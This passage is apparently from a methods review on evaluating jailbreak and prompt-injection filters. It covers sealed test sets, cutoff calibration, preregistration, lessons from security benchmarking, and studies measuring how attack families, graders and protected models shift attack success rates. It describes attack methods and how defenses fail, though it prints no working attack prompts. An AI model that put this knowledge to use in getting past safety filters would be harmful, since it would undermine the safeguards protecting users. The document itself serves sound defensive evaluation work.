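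Medical researchers apply such thresholds less strictly. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* describes the criteria as guidelines rather than strict rules, and Avery and colleagues point out that funders may accept a "rescue plan" with revised criteria. Researchers running a British trial of obesity surgery expected 30% of eligible patients to agree to take part. When fewer did, they lowered the early target to 20% and went ahead. A Sheffield trial that encouraged middle-aged people to exercise missed its criteria and continued with changes, but later closed early because it couldn't recruit and keep enough participants. Researchers stopped a trial of a talking scale for obese children after it failed every criterion.

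Revising a recruitment target does not make a treatment look more effective, so this flexibility does little harm in a trial. Revising a screening cutoff for filters is also forgivable if the team has not yet run the sealed test, although it wastes sealed prompts on weaker filters. The team can't revise the rule for the sealed test, because the validity of the claim depends on that rule.

If several filters pass the pilot, the simplest option is to advance only the one that let through the fewest pilot attacks, using false refusals to break ties. The team could instead test three finalists on the sealed set and divide the 5% error among them, which lowers the cutoff from 38 successful attacks in 500 to 35. Or it could rank the three by pilot score, test them in that order with the full cutoff of 38, and stop at the first failure. With either method of testing three, the team can claim a rate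 below 10% for every filter that passes, but the lowest of the three sealed scores would still be biased low as an estimate of that filter's true rate.

### The detector's own cutoff

The detector cutoff, the suspicion score above which a filter blocks a request, is part of the defense and is separate from the advancement threshold, which is used to judge the defense. The team must set the cutoff on different data from those it uses to report the false refusal rate and the attack success rate. If the team lowers the cutoff until the filter blocks exactly 5% of harmless pilot requests, the true false refusal rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

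Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for choosing such settings safely in *Learn then Test* (2021). It starts from a finished model and a setting, written λ, that changes what the model does. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk R(λ) as the average loss on new data. For a filter, λ can be the detector cutoff, and the loss can be 1 if the filter blocks a harmless request and 0 if it doesn't, so R(λ) is the false refusal rate. The aim is to choose a cutoff for which

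P(R(λ) ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated chance of choosing a cutoff that breaks the limit. The method has four steps:

1. List the possible cutoffs before looking at the calibration data, a set kept for this purpose.
2. For each cutoff, use the calibration data to test the hypothesis that its true risk is above the limit.
3. Correct the tests for the number of cutoffs, so that the chance of even one false rejection is at most δ.
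4. Use any cutoff for which the test rejected the hypothesis.

Suppose the team has 500 harmless calibration requests, a limit of 5%, ten possible cutoffs and a δ of 10%. If it divides δ equally, each cutoff gets 1%, and the team can use only cutoffs at which the filter blocks at most 13 of the 500 requests. If it instead tests the cutoffs in a fixed order, it can give each test the full 10% and use cutoffs that block up to 18 requests. It starts with the highest cutoff, which blocks the least, and works down until one fails. This is valid because the team can accept a cutoff that breaks the limit only if the first such cutoff passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

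Among the cutoffs that pass, the team can choose the one that stops the most attacks, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. But it can't report the attack success rate measured on the data it used to make that choice. *Learn then Test* can also handle limits on both rates together, but it may then return no cutoff. That result is valid, and more useful than a cutoff that appears to work because the team searched for it.

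### A detector that set its cutoff on its test data

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a commercial detector for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Both authors list addresses at Constellation Network, and the paper advises "customers" on how to read its claims and mentions a "deployed model", so they are evidently testing their own company's product. The paper treats results from rival companies' tests of their own products as upper bounds, and the same caution applies to its own results.

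The evaluation covered 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. It used cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. It applied the same detector cutoff to every dataset, which is better than the common practice of tuning a cutoff for each. At that cutoff, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless samples.

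The paper contradicts itself about how the authors chose the cutoff. It says in three places that they used the held-out predictions behind the headline results, and in another that they used separate validation data. Its figures support the first account. The cutoffs from the validation data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 with a median of 0.50, and at 0.50 the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless samples rather than 1.0%. The 1.0% rate is therefore probably a limit the authors imposed when choosing the cutoff on these data, not an independent test result. The error is likely to be small because they tuned only one number on roughly 3,300 harmless samples.

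The comparisons with competitors are a bigger problem. For these, Goehausen and Sousa readjusted the cutoff on each dataset to match a competitor's false-positive rate, then scored the detector on the same samples. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping". On BIPIA, a set of 125 samples, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 80.2% to 91.9%. That turned a 7.8-point deficit against the best competitor into a 3.9-point lead. Apart from a separate column for one competitor, the main table also includes a readjusted result only if it improves on the detector's original score, a rule that would be indefensible even with fresh data.

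### Making the commitment credible

Goehausen and Sousa's conflicting accounts would matter less if a dated document recorded when and how they set the cutoff. Preregistration provides one, because researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and decision rules to a public registry before they collect data, and the registry records the date.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on the behavior of AI agents need preregistration more than experiments on people do, because each extra run costs little. She simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. Depending on the combination, the models seemed to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their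 agreement as a robustness check.

In her template, a team records the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, and the rules for handling refused or garbled answers. A team can adjust these details without noticing that it is changing the result. For the sealed test, the example team would also register the filter's code, the detector cutoff, the number of tries per attack and the limit of 38 successes in 500.

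Vaccaro cites an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues that registering an experiment has little point if anyone can run it in 30 seconds for a dollar. She replies that cheap runs make an undisclosed search easier. But they also make it easy to run everything first and register the version that worked. Researchers using the template must therefore report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and attest that data collection has not begun. A dishonest team can lie about both, but the requirement makes a false claim riskier. It also helps an honest team, because readers who know that the filter was the best of 20 can discount its pilot score.

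*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes registering an analysis and then running it on the next model to be released. This is a stronger safeguard because nobody can have tuned a prompt on a model that did not exist. A safety team could similarly commit to testing its filter on the first suitable collection of attacks published after the registration date.

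A team can also use hashes to prove that its files have not changed. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The example team could publish the hash of its sealed prompts without revealing any of them, then release the prompts after the test so that others can check the match. This works only if an outsider recorded the hash before the test, since a team that keeps its own records could change the files and calculate a new hash.

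The thesis by He shows how this works on a small budget. A script checked hashes of the hypotheses, the 150 test questions and the defense settings, and raised an error if any of these files changed. The document with the hypotheses dates from 4 October 2026, before the first attack. One registered prediction was that attacks on the concept map would work better than planted text. The thesis reports that this prediction failed, since attacks on the concept map succeeded 22 times in 150, compared with 33 for planted text. It also reports that the registered test of the defense against planted text never took place. Without the registration, readers would have had little reason to notice that this test was missing.

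### What a fixed plan can waste

A common objection to fixed rules is that they keep researchers from using what they learn midway. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence can force researchers to report an analysis they later recognize as poor. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask for registration once the project plan is complete but describe the plan as "not carved in stone". Evaluators can return to earlier stages if they document and justify their changes.

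The usual reply is that researchers can amend a plan if they date each amendment before the results it affects. The thesis on building rules has 16 such amendments, all added to the registered document without changing its original text. Five, dated 10 and 11 October, set out how the document filter would work, a week before the main test of the defense on 18 October. On 21 October, after that test, an amendment softened the answer-checking layer's response to doubtful answers, and another withdrew the change the same day. The thesis treats the 18 October results as the main ones and reports two later corrected runs beside them.

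Another change in the same thesis was reasonable because it was made before the full run. The original plan for checking the automatic scoring against a second language model required that model to give identical replies when asked twice. In a trial with two answers, the model's two replies about one answer differed by a single synonym but gave the same score. The new rule required at least 90% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts to match, and all 58 did.

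A team can make some changes without an amendment if it registers the decision rule in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of a study that will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The example team could similarly commit to replacing its pilot attacks if fewer than 20% of them beat the undefended model.

If the team finds a fault only after opening the sealed set, a dated amendment can't restore the original guarantee. Suppose the team discovers that the judge marked polite refusals as harmful answers. It should correct the judge, rescore all 500 prompts, and report the attack success rate under both the registered rule and the corrected one. Readers can then see how much the claim depends on a decision the team made after seeing the score.

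## What security benchmarking learned about reused data

Computer security researchers tested detectors on shared data long before jailbreak filters existed, and have documented how reuse distorted their results. Like prompt filters, intrusion and malware detectors separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. Fuzzing research compares noisy search methods on a few targets, and biometric testers must estimate very small error rates.

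### Intrusion detection and data that never retired

In 1998 and 1999, the US defense research agency DARPA funded the first large comparisons of intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for attacks. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and inserted attacks. It gave developers several weeks of labeled traffic for training and tested their detectors on further weeks without labels. For the original participants, this was close to a sealed test. The laboratory later released the data, and a processed version of the 1998 traffic became the KDD Cup 99 contest set. Researchers kept testing new detectors on both datasets for more than a decade, although the labels were public.

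In a 2000 critique of the DARPA evaluations, John McHugh pointed out that nobody had shown that the simulated background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms, so the measured false alarm rates might not apply to any real network. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) cites McHugh on a further problem. The longer a public dataset is in use, the more researchers learn its characteristics and build that knowledge into new methods, even if they never train on the test files.

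In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the records in both the training and test files of KDD Cup 99 were duplicates, mostly from attacks that flood a network with near-identical traffic. A detector that recognized the common floods scored well even if it missed the rare attacks. The example team would have the same problem if 400 of its 500 sealed prompts were rewordings of one role-play script. A filter that stopped only that script would have an attack success rate of 20%. Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD, a version without the duplicates, but it contained the same simulated attacks, and researchers reused it too.

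Careful studies still disagree about which kind of detector is best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes one comparison in which a random forest, a fairly simple method, reached 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network reached 98%. In two other comparisons, neural networks came first, a different one each time. Le attributes the disagreement to evaluation design, because the studies differ in every design choice known to shift scores by more than the gaps between detectors. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from published results, since nobody has rerun the detectors under one design.

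### Malware detection and time-ordered splits

Malware researchers usually evaluated their detectors by cross-validation with random splits, so a detector could be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split puts at least one variant of nearly every family into the training data. But a deployed detector will encounter families that did not exist when it was trained.

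*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It compared ten-part cross-validation with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the two later years. An extended version (2024) used 259,230 apps and tested on four later years. Both papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware caught).

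| Detector | Apps | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 129,728 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 129,728 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 259,230 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 259,230 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

These drops have two causes that the table does not separate. The random split gave detectors an unfair advantage by letting them train on relatives of the test apps, and malware also changed over the years. Because malware changes, a random split estimates performance on a population that the detector will never face. Pendlebury and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation would give a reasonable estimate if malware never changed.

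The choice of split also changed which detector looked best. In the original papers, MaMaDroid had the highest score, with an F1 of up to 0.99. With a realistic share of malware but random splits, Drebin and a deep-learning detector looked about equal. With time-ordered splits, the deep-learning detector did best over the two test years, although Drebin was ahead for the first few months. A team that picks a malware detector by cross-validation may therefore well pick the wrong one. On ImageNet, by contrast, most of the improvement from one model to the next carried over to new images.

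MaMaDroid's score of 0.99 came from data in which 86% of the apps were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on data that was 90% malware and tested it in time order. It scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the test with 90% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for future evaluations:

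1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. The malicious and harmless items in each test period must come from the same period.
3. The share of malicious items in the test data must match the share in real use.

The second rule matters because a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by their use of programming functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Breaking this rule raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 on the first dataset but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger one, so the error does not always inflate a detector's score.

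### Fuzzing and too few runs

A fuzzer looks for software faults by feeding a program many partly random inputs and recording which ones crash it. Because the search is random, results can vary more between two runs of the same fuzzer than between two different fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare fuzzers on a single run each.

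Klees and colleagues spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast. On a program called nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone comparing only those two runs would have picked the wrong fuzzer. The result also depended on how long the fuzzers ran. With a different set of starting files, AFL was significantly ahead on nm after six hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24.

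Counts of successes were just as unreliable. Fuzzers produce many inputs that trigger the same fault, so researchers use rules of thumb to remove repeats. AFL's rule treated 57,142 crashes of one program as unique, but nine fixes to the program's code eliminated all of them. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more actual faults. Counts of jailbreaks may be unreliable for the same reason, since a filter that blocks 50,000 generated attacks may have blocked variations on only nine ideas.

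Most papers also tested a few hand-picked programs, with little overlap between papers. AFLFast did better than AFL on a group of related programs that included nm, but had no statistically significant advantage on two image-processing programs. Readers cannot rule out that targets were chosen to suit the result, though Klees and colleagues do not accuse anyone of this. A new fuzzer that is no better than an existing one will beat it on about 10 of 20 programs by chance, so a paper that reports only seven of the 20 could show seven wins.

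Klees and colleagues recommended repeating runs and applying a statistical test, running each for at least 24 hours, measuring success by known faults, and using a shared benchmark. They used 30 runs. Three years later, none of the studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) had used 30, and only one reported a standardized effect size. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues examined 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. The number of runs ranged from three to 20, 61% of the papers used no benchmark, and 76% of the 753 test programs appeared in only one paper. They also tried to reproduce eight papers' results and could not fully confirm the claims of any.

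Three runs of each fuzzer are too few for a standard two-sided rank test to reach the 5% level. If two fuzzers are equally good, there is still a 10% chance that every run of one beats every run of the other, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The same limit applies to Moutesidis's pilot, which had three runs per version. With five runs each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

A shared benchmark prevents researchers from choosing convenient targets, but it brings back adaptive reuse, because everyone then develops fuzzers on the same programs. Schloegel and colleagues cite advice from Böhme and colleagues to split the benchmark programs into a training set and a validation set. The benchmark must also contain realistic faults. LAVA-M, the most widely used benchmark, appeared in 17% of the papers, but its faults are artificial and easy for fuzzers to find.

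### Biometric testing and the rule of 30

Some biometric testers keep their data from developers. In NIST's face recognition evaluations, developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see. This prevents a developer from training on the test images or dropping the difficult ones. Some information still leaks, because NIST publishes the scores and accepts new versions from the same developers. Very large image sets and limits on how often a developer can resubmit probably keep the effect small.

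Biometric testers also use George Doddington's rule of 30 to decide when they have seen enough errors to quote a rate. The rule requires at least 30 observed errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. This is because a count of rare, independent errors has a standard deviation of about its own square root. For 30 errors, that is 5.5, or 18% of the count, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side, or about 30%.

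With 500 sealed prompts, the example team would see 30 successful attacks only if the attack success rate were about 6%. Measuring a rate of 2% as precisely would take 1,500 prompts, and a rate of 0.1% would take 30,000. If fewer than 30 attacks succeed, the team can still report an upper bound, but it should not present the measured rate as a precise figure.

The rule assumes independent errors, but some people's fingerprints or faces fail repeatedly, much as attacks from one family tend to succeed together. Biometric testers therefore try to recruit many people instead of recording many attempts by a few.

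### Data snooping in 30 security papers

Arp and colleagues checked 30 security papers that use machine learning for ten common pitfalls. The papers came from the four leading security conferences over ten years, and two reviewers assessed each one. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, in which the data do not represent the real problem, and it was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, in which a model benefits from information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Arp and colleagues chose prominent papers instead of a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

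They divide data snooping into three kinds. Test snooping occurs when researchers use the test set before the final evaluation, for example to choose which features a detector should examine. It is easy to miss when researchers calculate how rare each word is across the whole dataset before splitting it. If the example team did this with all 600 prompts, its filter would depend on the sealed prompts even if nobody had read them or seen a score. Temporal snooping occurs when researchers ignore dates, as in the malware studies, or rely on old public datasets whose peculiarities are well known. Selective snooping occurs when researchers remove data for reasons that would not be known in use, such as leaving out apps that few virus scanners flag. The team in the earlier example did something similar when it inspected 12 successful attacks and dropped eight as ambiguous.

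Biased parameter selection is a special case of snooping in which researchers tune a detector's settings on the test data. For example, the developers of the product detector described earlier apparently set its cutoff on the predictions they then reported. Using a separate validation set is enough to prevent biased parameter selection. Arp and colleagues often could not tell whether a paper had this problem, because it did not explain how its authors chose the settings. They also surveyed 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 replied. Of those, 62% considered biased parameter selection easy to avoid, while 44% had no opinion on whether data snooping was easy to avoid.

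The four case studies measured how much some of the other pitfalls distort results, but they did not measure either of these problems. Several of the cases concern shortcuts, which are accidental differences between hostile and harmless data that a detector can exploit. For temporal snooping, Arp and colleagues refer to Pendlebury and colleagues and an earlier study.

In one case, researchers trained the Drebin malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught 85%. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognize where an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless.

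Another case involved recorded traffic from an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. A detector built from 13 neural networks caught 88% of the malicious packets at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. All normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack far easier to spot than it would be on a real network.

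A prompt filter can take the same kind of shortcut. Suppose the example team copies its attacks from a public collection and its harmless requests from customer conversations. The attacks will tend to be longer, better punctuated and more often in English, and a filter trained on those differences could do well on both rates without recognizing an attack. A sealed set drawn from the same two sources would not reveal the problem. The team needs harmless requests that resemble the attacks in source and style.

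### Why most alarms can be false

Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that when attacks are rare, even an accurate intrusion detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. A million requests contain 100 attacks, of which the filter flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

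In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so when attacks are rare, almost all the possible improvement comes from lowering f. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct for a filter that detects 99% of attacks.

| False alarm rate | Half of requests are attacks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
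|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests corresponds to the first column of results, where the filter looks excellent at all of these false alarm rates. Arp and colleagues call misreading such results the base rate fallacy. They found it clearly present in 10% of the papers, and 77% of the authors who replied to their survey agreed it is common in the field.

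How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If people review each flagged conversation and only one in 10,000 conversations is an attack, they will spend 99% of their time on harmless ones. If the filter refuses flagged requests automatically, the main concern is the 1% of harmless requests it blocks, and the share of correct alarms matters less. A team would usually want to know both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmless requests that are blocked.

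Verifying a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.01% of harmless requests takes 30,000 harmless requests with none blocked. But harmless requests are easier to collect than attacks, so a team with real users can measure this rate well.

### The same pitfalls in language-model research

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of review for security research involving language models. Fifteen researchers checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. About half the papers studied the security of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding faults in code. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only about 16% of the pitfall instances that the reviewers found.

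Evertz and colleagues found that data leakage, in which test data may have entered a model's training, was present or likely in 65% of the papers they reviewed (a later passage gives 57%). More than half of these cases were only "likely", meaning that the test data were public before the model's training ended and nobody outside the company could check whether they were used. These unconfirmed cases and a difference in definitions make the figure hard to compare with the 73% that Arp and colleagues found for data snooping. But there is no sign in either review that the problem has gone away.

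To estimate the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues trained a small model to find faulty code and added part of the test set to its training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the score rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked. They then looked for leakage in seven existing models by giving each one the first halves of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from a public dataset. No model could complete any of them, even approximately. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized that dataset, although a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to reproduce it.

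To avoid data leakage, they recommend testing on data created after the model's training ended. If that is impossible, researchers can compare the model's performance on older and newer items or test directly for memorization.

The most common pitfall was failing to identify a model's exact version, which 74% of the papers did throughout. In a test of 1,000 attempts to extract a secret key, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against a later one. Someone who repeats a defense evaluation knowing only that it used "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could get a very different result without making a mistake.

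### What carries over to AI defenses

Keeping related items on one side of a split is probably the most useful practice for defense teams to copy. Suppose the example team had collected 600 prompts from 10 attack families of 60 and drawn its 100 pilot prompts at random. The chance that the pilot would miss at least one family is about one in 10,000. The other 500 prompts would test whether the filter stops new examples of familiar attacks, much as cross-validation did for malware. To test the filter on unfamiliar attacks, the team has to remove exact and near duplicates and then put whole families in the sealed set.

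Splitting by family shows how little information many test sets contain. If 500 sealed prompts come from 10 families of 50, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the design effect is 15.7. The set then gives about as much information as 32 independent prompts. The same number of prompts from 50 families of 10 would give about as much as 135. Few teams collect 50 distinct kinds of attack, probably because doing so is much harder than filling in templates.

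Time-ordered splits also apply to AI safety defenses, but attacks should be dated by when their method first became known. A role-play script from 2023 with a crime added last week is still an old attack. The team could develop its filter on methods published before a certain date and test it on later ones, after checking that no later method is a renamed version of an earlier one. The same cutoff should apply to the training data of any language model inside the filter, since that data may include discussions of the newer attacks.

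AI safety evaluations can easily adopt the practice of having outsiders hold the test data, which removes the temptation to look at a failure or rerun the test. Repeated runs matter most when the defense involves training. Two training runs with the same method can produce models of different strength, so comparing one run of each method risks the same error as comparing single runs of two fuzzers. For a fixed filter, testing new attack families is usually a better use of the budget than more runs on the same prompts.

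Malware researchers could estimate the real share of apps that are malicious, and published figures for Android range from 6% to 19%. The share of chatbot requests that are attacks is not as stable, because one person with a script can multiply the attacks overnight and a filter known to be weak may attract more. A team should therefore report the attack success rate and false refusal rate separately, and calculate the share of alarms that are correct at several assumed attack frequencies.

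The biggest difference between attacking malware detectors and attacking language models is how easily attackers can produce new attacks. A malware author trying to avoid detection has to change a program without breaking it. Someone attacking a language model can rephrase a request in ordinary words, switch languages or invent a story, and can have another model write hundreds of variations. Pendlebury and colleagues tracked a malware detector's decline month by month over two years, but a prompt filter could lose much of its value within days of someone publishing a new trick. Even a strict time-ordered test covers only attacks that people had already devised without studying the new filter.

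## What new prompts cannot fix: attacks, graders and models seen in development

A sealed set removes selection bias only for attacks from the same source as the sealed prompts, scored by the same grader and aimed at the same protected model. Suppose the example team's filter lets through 5% of attacks from the 10 families in its pilot and 40% of attacks from other families. Five hundred new prompts from the 10 pilot families will give a score near 5%, even if the team keeps them sealed. If a fifth of real attacks come from other families, the filter will let through 12% of real attacks.

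New prompts leave at least four kinds of exposure in place, and each needs its own test:

| Exposure | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|
| The developers knew the attack family | Attacks from a family that nobody used in development |
| The developers tuned the defense with the grader | A second grader, with people checking a sample |
| The developers worked with the protected model | The unchanged defense on another model |
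| A model's training data included the public prompts | Newly written prompts |

### A replication with frozen settings

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a model. Guards often miss disguised harmful requests, so the researchers added a step that restates each request in plain words before the guard screens it. In a further version, the guard screened the text both before and after the restatement. They tried five guards on two models, testing each guard alone, with the restatement, and with both checks. They counted a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any of eleven attacks worked.

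The researchers made all their design decisions on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They then reran the whole experiment on the next 100 requests without changing any threshold or setting. The second check lowered attack success in all ten combinations of guard and model, on both the old and new requests. Oddly, the restatement made attacks on one guard more successful both times. Of 32 comparisons between old and new requests, two differed at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

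This is good evidence about the direction of the effects but weaker evidence about their size. With 100 requests in each set, a success rate near 70% would have had to change by about 20 percentage points for the difference to remain significant after the correction. The restatement helped by an average of 5.3 points on the old requests and 10.0 on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they had not fitted their results to the first 100 requests, but they do not claim that the numbers would hold on another benchmark.

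They also kept a known fault in the replication. The model that prepared one of the attacks had refused to write 26 of the first 100 prompts and 24 of the second 100, so those attempts could only fail. Repairing only the new prompts would have made the new attacks stronger and spoiled the comparison.

The researchers label one promising analysis exploratory. In it, adding a different kind of defense to theirs lowered attack success to 30%, compared with 43% for the best set-up in the main experiment. But they tried this on only one guard and one model, without correcting for multiple tests, and the combination still refused 84% of harmless requests.

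### Attacks the developers already knew

The replication used the same eleven attacks on both sets of requests, so it could not test unfamiliar attacks. Four of the eleven do provide some separate evidence, because the researchers added them six weeks after fixing the wording of the restatement step. The restatement had a significant effect on these four in eight of the ten combinations.

Even so, the choice of attacks determined which part of the defense appeared to help. With all eleven attacks, the benefit of the second check remained significant after correction in eight of ten combinations, and the benefit of the restatement in none. Without one particular attack, the second check's benefit remained significant in two combinations and the restatement's in nine, so a team that didn't know about that attack would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

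In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a similar reversal between two attack families. They put seven defenses, one at a time, in front of the open model Vicuna-7B and searched for successful attacks against each. Each rate below comes from three runs on 100 harmful requests.

| Defense | Attack success, first family | Attack success, second family |
|---|---|---|
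| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Safety instructions placed before the conversation | 75% | 7% |

Against the first family, the guard looks nearly perfect and the instructions look useless. Against the second, the guard is hardly better than no defense, and the instructions do best. The first search tried 720 candidate prompts per request and the second tried a median of 24. This difference probably explains why most rates are lower in the last column, but not why the guard did worse against the smaller search.

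Testing on one held-out attack family can show that a defense depends on familiar attacks, but not how many other families would succeed. Suppose the example team's filter stops all five families in a held-out set. Even if those five were a random sample of future families, up to 45% of future families could still beat the filter, because at that rate a sample of five would include none of them about 5% of the time. Held-out families are rarely a random sample, but splitting them by date, as malware researchers do, at least imitates the order in which they reach a deployed filter.

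The choice of attack also disrupted Alotaibi and Ahmed's registered plan. They wanted to know whether defenses fail on the same requests, and they fixed their hypotheses and the main pairs of defenses to compare before the first run. One pair was meant to show whether defenses of the same type fail together. But one defense in that pair let nothing through under the first attack family, so there were no failures to compare and they added another pair. They disclose this change, and it does little harm because they report all 21 possible pairs. They also disclose that they replaced a registered hypothesis about false refusals with a broader claim.

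No pair of defenses failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack did with no defense present. The correlation between such undefended runs averaged 0.62, which is the baseline, and the highest correlation for any pair of defenses was 0.65. No pair was above the baseline after two runs, but a third run lowered the baseline and put five pairs slightly above it. The three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.09, so the small margins for those five pairs mean little.

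### A grader that helped build the defense

A team that tunes a defense keeps the changes that lower its measured attack success rate. Some of those changes may lower it by producing harmful answers that the grader mistakes for safe ones. Suppose a tuned filter's true attack success rate is 10% and the grader misses half of the harmful answers. The measured rate will be about 5% on the pilot prompts and on new ones, because the grader makes the same mistakes on both.

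A second grader that nobody used in development may catch this, but two language models can make the same mistakes. People should therefore also label a sample of answers, including some that both graders call safe. Suppose the grader flags 25 of the example team's 500 sealed answers as harmful. People check all 25 and agree on 20, then check a random 100 of the other 475 and find four that are harmful. At that rate, the grader missed about 19 harmful answers among the 475, so the estimated attack success rate is 39 of 500, or 7.8%, instead of the grader's 5%. The 95% interval for four in 100 is 1.1% to 9.9%, so the attack success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The team would learn more by checking more unflagged answers than by adding a third grader.

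Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their main grader gave different verdicts on identical text in 4.7% of repeated pairs, so they graded each answer five times and took the majority verdict. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting the 240 as safe would have made the attack success rate under the first family 7 to 9 points too low for most of the defenses.

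One of the two authors then labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. On the 341 answers where the five gradings had split, the annotator agreed with the majority 56% of the time, no better than chance. On 80 answers where all five had matched, agreement was 79%. The annotator labeled 494 of the 618 answers harmful, while the automated graders labeled 402 harmful. Most of the sampled answers were difficult cases, so these shares do not describe the whole dataset. Using the human labels raised attack success by up to 6 points per defense and did not change the conclusion about pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that a single annotator who is also an author provides only a limited check.

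A grader can get attack success rates wrong and still rank defenses correctly. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a second judge rescored the same stored answers and was more lenient throughout, but it put the three set-ups in the same order for every guard. Such a disagreement is acceptable for a team that only wants to choose between two filters, but it makes a reported attack success rate of 5% unreliable.

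### The model behind the defense

Developers can also fit a defense to behavior specific to the model it protects. They can check for this by freezing the defense and testing it on another model, preferably one from a different developer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna. One of the defenses sends the model several slightly altered copies of each request and returns an answer typical of the majority. With Vicuna, it lowered attack success from 76% to 54% on a shared set of prompts. With Llama-2, on another shared set, attack success was 15% without the defense and 17% with it. The defense relies on the alterations to disrupt attacks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that on some models the alterations may weaken refusals instead.

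Another defense, a probe, reads the model's internal activations, so the researchers had to retrain it for Llama-2. It blocked 30 of 800 attack prompts on Vicuna and 514 on Llama-2. The higher count doesn't show that the probe worked better on Llama-2, because nearly all of the attacks it blocked there would have failed anyway. Testers can find such attacks only by running the same prompts with no defense.

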